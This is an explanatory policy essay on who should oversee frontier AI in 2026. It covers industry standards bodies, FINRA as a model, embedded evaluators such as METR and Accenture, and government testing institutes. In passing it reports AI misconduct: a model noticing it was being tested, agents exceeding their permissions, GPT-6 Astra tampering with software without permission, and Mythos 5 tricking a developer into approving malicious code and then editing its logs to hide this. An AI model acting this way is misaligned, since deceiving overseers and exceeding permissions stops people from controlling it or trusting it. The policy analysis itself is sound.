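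Meta put $65 million into the 2026 elections and then withdrew $25 million, according to a journalist whom thezvi quotes. Thezvi takes the withdrawal as a sign that opponents of regulation were losing ground, though Meta may have had other reasons. The remaining $40 million is still a large sum for a company to spend on influencing who writes its rules.

A draft bill is better evidence of what a company wants than its lobbying totals, which cannot show whether it wanted a stronger or weaker law. Anyone who has the bill can compare its clauses with what the company says in public. The public could do this with Anthropic's bill only because someone leaked it. Cimino said Anthropic had shared the bill to get early feedback and that it did not include everything the company would like to see passed. That is a normal way to negotiate, but legislators might reasonably ask every AI company to publish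 the bills it circulates.

### Where Congress stood in December 2026

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. The FRONTIER Act was one of several competing bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to maintain ways of shutting their systems down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, and Casar called for a ban again in response to Amodei's November essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer wanted the government itself to review the most advanced models because he thought private audits were not enough.

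The Democrats, who won the midterm elections and take over Congress in 2027, argue that the speed of AI development makes action necessary, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). Companies that want weak federal rules and broad preemption therefore have a reason to seek a deal in the last weeks of the old Congress. Thezvi had warned against such a deal before Anthropic's draft appeared. Anthropic promised in October to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The new text will show whether the company's lobbyists are asking for what Amodei now proposes.

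## Would an industry-funded watchdog or embedded evaluators be independent?

While Congress debated these bills, the AI companies offered to pay for outside checks by an industry-wide watchdog and by evaluators working inside each company. Industry funding does not rule out independence. American brokers fund FINRA, which fines them and can bar them from the business. But brokers have to pay and can't switch to a gentler regulator, whereas most of what the AI companies have offered is voluntary.

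### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, published the best-known plan for a watchdog. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, wants the United States to create a standards body that the federal government would oversee and that industry would mostly fund. It would work as follows:

1. The body picks a set of benchmarks and updates them regularly. Any model that scores high enough counts as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin. Weaker models, such as those of most start-ups and universities, are exempt.
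2. Developers share each frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release. At first they do this voluntarily.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. It develops the first tests in consultation with the developers. Later it writes its own and keeps them secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.
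4. Once the process has proved itself, a model has to pass before its developer can release it in the United States.
5. If the dangers grow, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

Google had suggested something similar in June. Its paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* points to private bodies that regulate under public supervision: FINRA, state bar associations, and the organisation that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid.

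Hassabis's essay says only that the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), based on an interview with him, reports that he wants independent members to hold a majority, which would keep the companies' representatives from outvoting them. How much a majority would help depends on who counts as independent. Hassabis would like Turing Award winners on the board, but one winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company.

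The most obvious objection is that the first stage is voluntary. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, as saying that under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He thinks international banking standards worked because countries that ignored them faced real consequences. Hassabis hopes that developers will want the prestige of a frontier label, but a developer could have that prestige and still withhold a model it expected to fail.

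The review's timing is a less obvious weakness. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company that handed over its model two days before release would comply. Even a full 30-day review would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

### From a federal watchdog to an industry body

The Trump administration was already working on a similar idea. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan in July, but Trump had not yet seen it. In June the administration had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two new models, and it had pressed OpenAI to change a release. Both companies complained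 that there were no settled rules.

The plan got as far as a draft executive order. It stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

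OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027 and that it would have no government oversight, although they had originally wanted some.

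The authority would set standards for tests and incident reports and certify outside auditors. The developers would therefore control the organisation that decides who is fit to audit them. According to 李, the authority would also work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. Meta and many open-source developers would probably be left out of the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry worry that open-source developers would have little say in the standards.

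Amodei has also asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that the companies can coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". A public supervisor could approve the safety agreements and reject a cartel, but the three companies' plan does not include one.

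The federal version was still under discussion in December. Trump had created a task force under Jay Clayton, a former head of the SEC, and given it 120 days to report on matters including standards for advanced models. Clayton has pointed to the SEC and the Federal Reserve as examples, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) listed a FINRA for AI among the ideas in circulation in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, though they would prefer a new expert agency.

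Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August but still chairs Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He says he will spend more time on policy.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that supervises more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public has to join, and a firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop. Members fund FINRA through compulsory fees. Its board must have more public members than industry members.

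The SEC supervises both FINRA's rulemaking and its enforcement. When FINRA drafts a rule, the SEC publishes it for comment and usually has to approve it before it takes effect. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself. FINRA inspects firms and punishes violations, but the SEC inspects FINRA, and a broker who loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private body that could keep AI models off the market would probably face the same objection, so it would need a public agency with legal authority over it. The SEC has explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, and Congress gave the federal energy regulator a similar role over the electricity grid in 2005, so Fortune (2026) overstates the case when it describes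 the SEC as the only federal agency with this authority. No agency has such authority over AI models, and the SEC's staff lack expertise in AI risks such as biological weapons.

A watchdog with few members also depends more on each one. If five developers funded an AI watchdog equally and one left in protest at a bad result, the watchdog would lose a fifth of its income. A typical brokerage firm pays a tiny fraction of FINRA's budget and can't stop paying without closing its business. Compulsory fees would remove most of this threat to an AI watchdog, but they would require a law.

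### The missing odd eighths

FINRA's present structure was shaped largely by a scandal at its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In the early 1990s the NASD regulated dealers and also owned Nasdaq, the market where many of them traded. The SEC supervised the NASD, as it now supervises FINRA.

Nasdaq dealers earned money from the spread, the gap between the price at which they bought a share and the slightly higher price at which they sold it. They quoted prices in steps of an eighth of a dollar (12.5 cents), and many of them competed in each popular stock, so the spread should often have been a single eighth.

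In their 1994 paper *Why do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted prices ending in odd eighths (one, three, five or seven eighths). Similar stocks on other American exchanges were quoted in all eighths. If every dealer avoids odd eighths, the spread between buying and selling prices cannot fall below 25 cents. At that spread, a customer who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again would pay $250, instead of $125 at a spread of one eighth. Christie and Schultz could not explain the pattern by trading volume or the other usual causes of wide spreads, and asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding.

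Newspapers reported the finding in late May 1994. Dealers in Amgen, Cisco, Intel and Microsoft immediately began to use odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Some economists defended the dealers, but such a sudden shift is hard to explain innocently when the only new thing about the stocks was the publicity.

Investors sued, and the dealers eventually paid about $1 billion to settle. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation and in July 1996 settled with 24 large dealers, who agreed to let the authorities monitor some of their traders' phone calls. The SEC reported a month later that traders had harassed colleagues who narrowed their spreads, and that the NASD had not properly investigated signs of the pricing convention. Dealers had too much influence over the NASD, which had pursued some of their competitors more vigorously than it pursued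 the dealers.

The NASD had already begun to separate its regulatory arm from the market, as a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman had recommended. The SEC censured the NASD and required it to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its governing boards and to spend an extra $100 million over five years on supervision and enforcement. New SEC rules made dealers display customers' orders when those orders offered a better price, and trading costs fell sharply. In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

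Outsiders could see what had happened at the NASD and repair it. The academics Christie and Schultz found the problem in price quotes that anyone could get, and the courts, the Justice Department and the SEC had the power to act on the finding. If the AI companies' standards authority ignored a dangerous practice, academics could not discover it from public data, and no agency would have the job of reforming the authority.

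Supervision by the SEC does not guarantee success either. The NASD, FINRA and the SEC all examined Bernard Madoff's firm, but none of them exposed his fraud before it collapsed in 2008. *Financial Crises Teach Us* (Steele, 2026) concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role in AI but cannot replace public oversight.

### Evaluators inside the company

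An embedded evaluator could see much that academics cannot. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators permanent access to its work, and said Anthropic would start. Altman promised similar access at OpenAI.

On 15 October Anthropic let in six people from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit that tests advanced models. They have desks, company laptops and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague.

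Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team does not normally see customer data, confidential legal advice or the design of the models, because METR also works with other developers and Anthropic fears leaks. Anthropic may share the design when a question seems important enough. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, which protects secrets but leaves fewer colleagues to catch mistakes.

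METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without permission. Anthropic can remove only passages that fall into categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly that a removal was unjustified, though it can't reveal what the passage said. That right is valuable because readers who learn of a disputed removal know to trust the rest of the report a little less.

Most evaluators will get less access than METR. Anthropic has created three levels, and only METR has the highest so far, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators at the middle level may publish without approval. At the lowest level, groups such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Suppose ten such reviews produce seven good results and three bad ones, and the company approves the seven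 good ones but only one bad one. The public then sees seven good results out of eight and thinks the company is doing better than it is.

METR's earlier work suggests why deeper access is useful. When OpenAI let it read GPT-5's written reasoning in 2025, METR found that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and in places correctly guessed that METR was the tester. A tester who saw only the model's answers could easily have missed this, which matters because a model may behave better during a test than afterwards. But METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication, whereas the Anthropic agreement does not let the company block publication.

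Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison hurts Anthropic's case, because banks get whole teams of examiners and "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Another security specialist, John Strand, calls the arrangement the best news of his week. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes both men.

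Krell's arithmetic seems right. Fladgate cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had exceeded acceptable bounds. If 10,000 of those were Anthropic's and each took 15 minutes to read, six people working full-time would need more than ten weeks to read them all. They will have to work from samples, which is tolerable if they choose the samples themselves but much less so if they rely on the company to point out what is interesting.

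The table compares METR's terms with those of the consulting firm Accenture, Anthropic's other large evaluator, and of American bank examiners.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | Anthropic | A public regulator |
| Who pays? | METR, from its own funds | Anthropic | Largely the banks, through compulsory fees |
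| Can the company end the access? | No law prevents it | No law prevents it | No |
| What can the evaluator publish? | Its findings, with limited redactions | Details still being worked out in September | Very little, as examination reports are confidential |
| Can it punish the company? | No | No | Its agency can |

Unlike bank examiners, who can demand documents and whose agencies can issue orders, METR has no power to order anything. It can speak publicly, though, which examiners mostly don't do. If Anthropic removed METR, the publicity would be embarrassing, especially after Amodei had promoted embedded evaluators so strongly. A less famous evaluator would have much less protection at a company whose chief executive had promised nothing.

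Legal power does not guarantee independence. After the 2008 crisis, the Columbia professor David Beim reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and reported that examiners had often been too deferential to the banks. The examiners had legal authority and no bank could fire them, but they worked among the bankers every day and depended on them for information. METR's six evaluators will likewise work among Anthropic's staff and depend on them for information, and these colleagues are friendly, clever and worried about the same dangers.

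### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

David Sacks and other critics say METR is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Both statements can be true, because a wealthy donor may own shares in Anthropic without being one of its executives. METR could answer this part of the charge by listing its donors' holdings in AI companies, or by refusing gifts above a certain size from anyone with a large holding. Companies have also given METR free access to models and computing credits for past evaluations. These are not income, but METR needs them to do its work.

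The personal ties are harder to remove. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR grew out of a research centre started by Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the same time as Amodei. 李 reports that Barnes and Christiano were both on a list of possible scientific advisers to the companies' new standards authority, although the organisers had not approached everyone on the list. If Barnes became an adviser, METR might need certification from a body its own founder advised.

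Few people know how to test a frontier model, and most of them learned at the companies or alongside people who now work there. An evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic, or has friends there, may go easy on it without noticing. A rule that bars evaluators from working for a company for a year or two after they assess it would reduce the problem but would deter some recruits.

Sacks may also worry that METR exaggerates the danger. Its staff tend to take the risk of catastrophe seriously, and if they overstated it, their reports would strengthen the case for the laws Anthropic wants. The ties would then make METR's findings too harsh rather than too lenient. Looking at who knows whom can't settle this, so it would be more useful to have a second group with different friends and opinions repeat some of METR's tests.

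### The Accenture contract

Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Anthropic announced on 18 September that people from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would evaluate its models from the inside. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. It also reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, so the figure is not a fee to Accenture. Anthropic says that funding should eventually come from a common pool or from government.

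On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make an embedded evaluator independent. They wrote that no frontier company should own or govern the evaluator, that the evaluator should have no other significant business with frontier companies, and that no payment should depend on what it finds.

Accenture does not meet the condition about other business. It helps companies adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic and plans to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. A finding that Claude was unsafe would hurt Accenture's sales. Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion and can easily afford to lose its evaluation fees, so the fees are probably the smaller problem. A pool would solve the problem with fees but not this larger conflict.

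Accenture has more people than METR and could supply hundreds of evaluators, whereas METR has sent six. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. One sensible division of the work would give Accenture the routine checks, where mistakes are easy to find, and leave judgements about catastrophic risk to an organisation that does not sell Claude.

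### Separating the standards from the testing

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, who have advised the government or think tanks on AI, propose limiting what industry money can fund. Their paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, would split a watchdog into separately funded parts. One part would define "safe" and "tested" and could take no money from AI companies. A second, which the companies could fund, would build and maintain shared testing tools. A third would handle evaluation.

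Having industry fund the testing tools and computers, but not the committee that defines "safe," puts its money where bias does the least harm. Anyone can inspect a testing tool and compare its results with another tool's, but a definition that favors the companies will distort every test that relies on it. Funding the committee from other sources is also affordable, because it needs far less money than the computers that run the tests.

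But neutral funding is scarce. The obvious source is the federal government, whose testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and that officials were recently asked to report informally to the White House. Funding from private donors raises the same questions that Sacks asks about METR.

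Nguyen and colleagues raise other problems that funding can't solve. A body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies, and some of its findings would be too dangerous to publish. Companies now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, so an evaluator may see only what the company chooses to show, however the evaluator is funded. Scientists also disagree on how to measure the risks. FINRA can usually tell whether a broker overcharged a customer, but a model that passes today's tests may fail better ones next year.

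A third party could also choose the evaluators. Random assignment was part of the package that made auditors in Gujarat more honest, and Anthropic's June framework mentions it. But Gujarat had plenty of qualified auditors. With only three or four capable evaluators, a developer would be assigned the same one every few years, and one evaluator's withdrawal could halt the system. Random assignment will work better once there are more evaluators, and guaranteed fees from a pool would encourage people to set them up.

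Elon Musk has suggested that rival developers test one another's models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a version of this in 2025 and published their findings. Rivals have a strong incentive to find faults, and they have the necessary skill, as did the inspectors whom utilities lent to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). But two companies that test each other repeatedly may become less critical, and neither wants the other to study its best unreleased model.

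### Private regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a bolder idea called regulatory markets. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses several private regulators, each with its own methods for achieving it. Every AI company has to hire one of these regulators and obey its rules, but can switch to another. The government checks the regulators instead of the companies, and can take away a regulator's licence.

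Private regulators could pay well enough to hire experts and would have a reason to invent cheaper and better tests, while a single agency has little reason to do either. In 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in which a licensed private body would certify developers. In return, the law would protect certified developers from lawsuits when customers misused their models. Developers that stayed out could still be sued as usual.

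One objection is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator, as banks that issued mortgage securities could choose among rating agencies. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by withdrawing licences, which works only if the government is likely enough to notice the leniency. Suppose a private regulator can earn an extra $20 million a year by going easy on a large developer, and losing its licence would cost it $200 million. Leniency is profitable unless the government has more than a 10% chance each year of catching it.

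For most products, the government could judge private regulators by their results. If one regulator's clients made toasters that started more fires, it could lose its licence. Catastrophes such as reactor meltdowns are too rare to judge regulators this way. If a lenient regulator let the yearly chance of a disaster among its clients rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, it would still have a 95% chance of going five years without one, and its record would then look as good as a strict regulator's. The government would have to recheck the private regulators' tests, so it would need many of the experts that the system was supposed to spare it from hiring.

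Another drawback of Ball's version is that if someone uses a certified model to commit a crime, the victim can't recover damages from the developer, even if the certifier was careless. Shielding developers this way also weakens the threat of lawsuits, one of the few pressures on AI companies that don't depend on the federal government. But if the government revoked a careless certifier's licence and its clients lost their protection as a result, developers would have a reason to avoid lax certifiers.

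California has begun to build something similar. SB 813, signed in 2026, sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models. Another law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. In November, a group of experts including Hadfield advised the state to go further by setting baseline standards for every AI company and requiring independent testing throughout training and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A common baseline limits how lenient a private regulator can be, as long as the state can tell when one has gone below it.

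## Who else could write the rules, and would they do better?

AI companies have a strong case for helping to write such a baseline, because they have the unreleased models and the records of what went wrong in training, and they employ most of the people who know how to test these systems. Rules written without their help could be useless. For example, a law might require proof, before training began, that a model would never deceive anyone. No existing test can prove that, so companies would have to stop work or, more likely, submit paperwork that everyone knew was meaningless.

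Even good tests go out of date. If a legislature had written the quick tests of biological knowledge into law in 2023, the law would still have required them after Anthropic's models began to pass most of them. This is one reason Schuett and colleagues would start with broad principles, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, rather than specific rules, such as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour. They also assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's precautions are adequate than at prescribing them in detail.

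Outsiders can write detailed rules that the companies themselves admire. As Schuett and colleagues note, Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels published by two American health agencies. The biosafety levels describe how laboratories should contain each kind of microbe, down to where to put the sinks for hand washing. The agencies could go into such detail because they employ people who work with microbes.

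Expertise also moves when people change jobs. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper on how to regulate the most capable models, had contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and that regulators needed information about the companies' work. Jade Leung, a lead author who was then at OpenAI, is now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government.

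### Evidence, drafts and decisions

A company can contribute what it knows without writing the law. Suppose legislators want companies to report cases in which an AI agent escapes from its test environment. A company might testify that its agents exceed their permissions thousands of times a month, mostly in trivial ways, and that requiring a report of every case would overwhelm the regulator. Legislators can use that information, and other witnesses can dispute it.

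If the company also drafts the clause, it might define an incident as an escape that causes "material harm to a third party". That definition leaves out every escape that happened to do no damage, and those are the warnings a regulator most needs. A busy committee could easily miss the omission because the definition sounds reasonable. The committee would still decide whether to pass the clause, but without having considered any other definition.

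Legislators can get most of the benefit of the companies' expertise by taking evidence from them in public and having someone else draft the rules. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told Axios that regulation "should never come from industry", and that government should have the authority despite its current capabilities. Those capabilities vary a lot between countries.

### What government testers can do

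The American testing centre, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The table compares it with Britain's AI Security Institute, using figures from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* and from the British institute.

| | American centre | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | About $15 million in 2026, including part of a loan | £66 million |
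| Staff | Less than a third as many as the British institute | More than 100 technical staff, plus others |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Power to block a model | None | None |
| Publication | Told in June to stop publishing its model assessments | Publishes many of its findings |

By August, Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year, or about the American centre's yearly funding every two hours. The centre still has some of the best technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But the safety reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published on their leading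 models this summer listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre.

Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Several of its leaders came from the companies it tests, but it has still published unwelcome results. In September it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tampered with software that others rely on without having permission, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

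A company that dislikes such findings can withhold its next model. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before releasing it on 1 September, although comparable American organisations had access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was reportedly the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no public explanation, and British officials suspected that it was aligning itself with the Trump administration. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies were expected to withhold new models.

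Money would not solve this problem, though it would help with others. The institute warned in July that cheap tests can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that the most informative tests "may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). In October the British government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In Washington, one draft bill would authorise $100 million for the American centre, while a more modest bill would authorise only $20 million.

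Public testers can also make mistakes. During one of the British institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to trick a real software developer into approving malicious code. When he grew suspicious, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump’s Safety Theater Makes No Sense*. The institute published an account of the incident and tightened its security. But in September, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute had not confirmed a meeting the committee had requested almost two months earlier.

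The American centre has a more basic conflict. Its official duties include both testing models for dangers and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth. The administration stopped the centre's reports in June, but the centre's website carries an assessment of a Chinese model released in the middle of that month. A government that wants its own industry to win has a reason to publish the faults of foreign models more readily than those of domestic ones.

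### Eighteen days in June

The clearest example of a government's power over a frontier model, and of how badly it can use that power, began on 12 June 2026. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also develops its own models, had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's new Fable model and expose its hacking abilities. Axios reports that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and its sister model, Mythos.

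The government used export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners. The order covered even foreign nationals who lived in the United States and worked for Anthropic, so the company blocked access for everyone to be sure of complying, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The controls lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted them on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

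The government may have been right to act, since the weakness seems to have been real and the models came back with better protection. But outsiders have no good way to judge. The administration's executive order on AI, signed that month, gave officials no way to stop a release, so they used export control law, which was written for another purpose. In the Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, calls export control "very poorly suited" to the job because it cut off allied governments just when they needed the models for cyber defence.

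The testing centre had apparently examined the model only days before, but Transformer reports that the centre's work had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle for influence among officials, business leaders and David Sacks. Anthropic was also suing the government over its treatment by the Pentagon, and Trump had said that "left-wing nut jobs" ran the company, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026). This doesn't prove that the order was a reprisal, but when no rule defines what makes a model too dangerous, outsiders can't tell a safety decision from a political one.

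Trump seems content with that arrangement. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. People who distrust the companies therefore have to consider who would hold the power instead, and under what rules.

### Would a regulator be too slow?

Sacks, himself a technology investor, has compared an agency that approves models before release to the DMV, the American driving-licence office, because models would wait in a queue while China carried on. He later added that fixed compliance costs would not suit the many small custom models that businesses now use, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which republishes an Axios article. Exempting those models would answer most of this second objection, though some of them could be dangerous if users remove their safeguards.

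Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that many regulated industries are thriving. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. Large chains probably comply more easily than family businesses, but the public is still better off with the rules. Most people also support licensing drivers and inspecting cars. As for China, Kahn points out that some of its AI laws are already stricter than America's, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

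Kahn's examples are better evidence against the claim that regulation destroys competition than against the claim about delay. A health inspector checks a restaurant's kitchen but doesn't have to approve each new dish. If an AI model stays ahead of its rivals for six months, a 30-day review takes up a sixth of that time. The loss is smaller if all its American rivals also have to wait, but Chinese developers would not face the same review. China has required companies to register public chatbots before launch since 2023, but that process is largely concerned with political content.

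Toner told Axios that checks before a release will always be under pressure to finish quickly. She would rather have someone assess the most capable models inside each company every quarter. Releases would not have to wait for routine assessments, and the assessors would see models that a company was using internally and might never sell. They would still need the power to stop a model if they found something serious.

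### Europe's code and Illinois's audits

The European Union has come closest to separating evidence, drafting and decisions. Its AI Act called for a code of practice to explain how developers of general-purpose models could comply. The European Commission appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others could comment on the drafts. The final text appeared in July 2025, and the Commission and the member states then decided whether it was adequate.

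The companies still had considerable influence. Model developers got their own workshops with the experts, and two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave them privileged access. Between the second and third drafts, large-scale discrimination moved from the main list of risks to a list that companies could choose to consider. The change suited developers, but they may not have caused it, since some independent experts also wanted the code to focus on catastrophes.

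The companies' deeper influence was on the form of the code. Its safety chapter requires each developer of the most powerful models to write a safety framework, much as Anthropic and OpenAI already did, and the drafters had few other examples to work from. Each developer must also define the level of risk it considers acceptable, so a company that signs the code still makes some of the most important decisions, although the Commission can challenge them. Signing is voluntary, because a developer may show that it complies with the Act in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

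Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or remove it from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $65 billion, the maximum fine would be almost $2 billion. The British and American testers have no comparable powers.

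But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may be unable to act on an accident like the break-in at Hugging Face. The Commission also has to regulate companies based in another country, whose government may interfere. It had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models when the June order cut off foreigners' access. In September, Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency the older Mythos 5 even though Mythos 5.1 was already out, according to TNW.

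American states can reach the companies more easily. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, which gives auditors time to learn the work but also gives the industry time to get the requirement removed. A federal law that displaced state rules on outside evaluation, as Anthropic's October draft would have done, could cancel the audits before they begin.

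States have no frontier testing laboratories, but they may not need them if they can use someone else's tests. New York did this with fire-safe cigarettes by adopting NIST's test. The federal AI testing centre is part of NIST, so its silence since June deprives both the states and the public of information. An auditor in Illinois with no public test to apply will probably have to rely on the developer's own framework, so the audit can show only whether the company followed its own rules.

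### Courts and insurers

Liability uses a company's expertise without relying on its advice. A company that knows it will have to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to work out which precautions are worth taking, so a court does not have to prescribe them before an accident. Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over internal documents, as they did with the tobacco companies.

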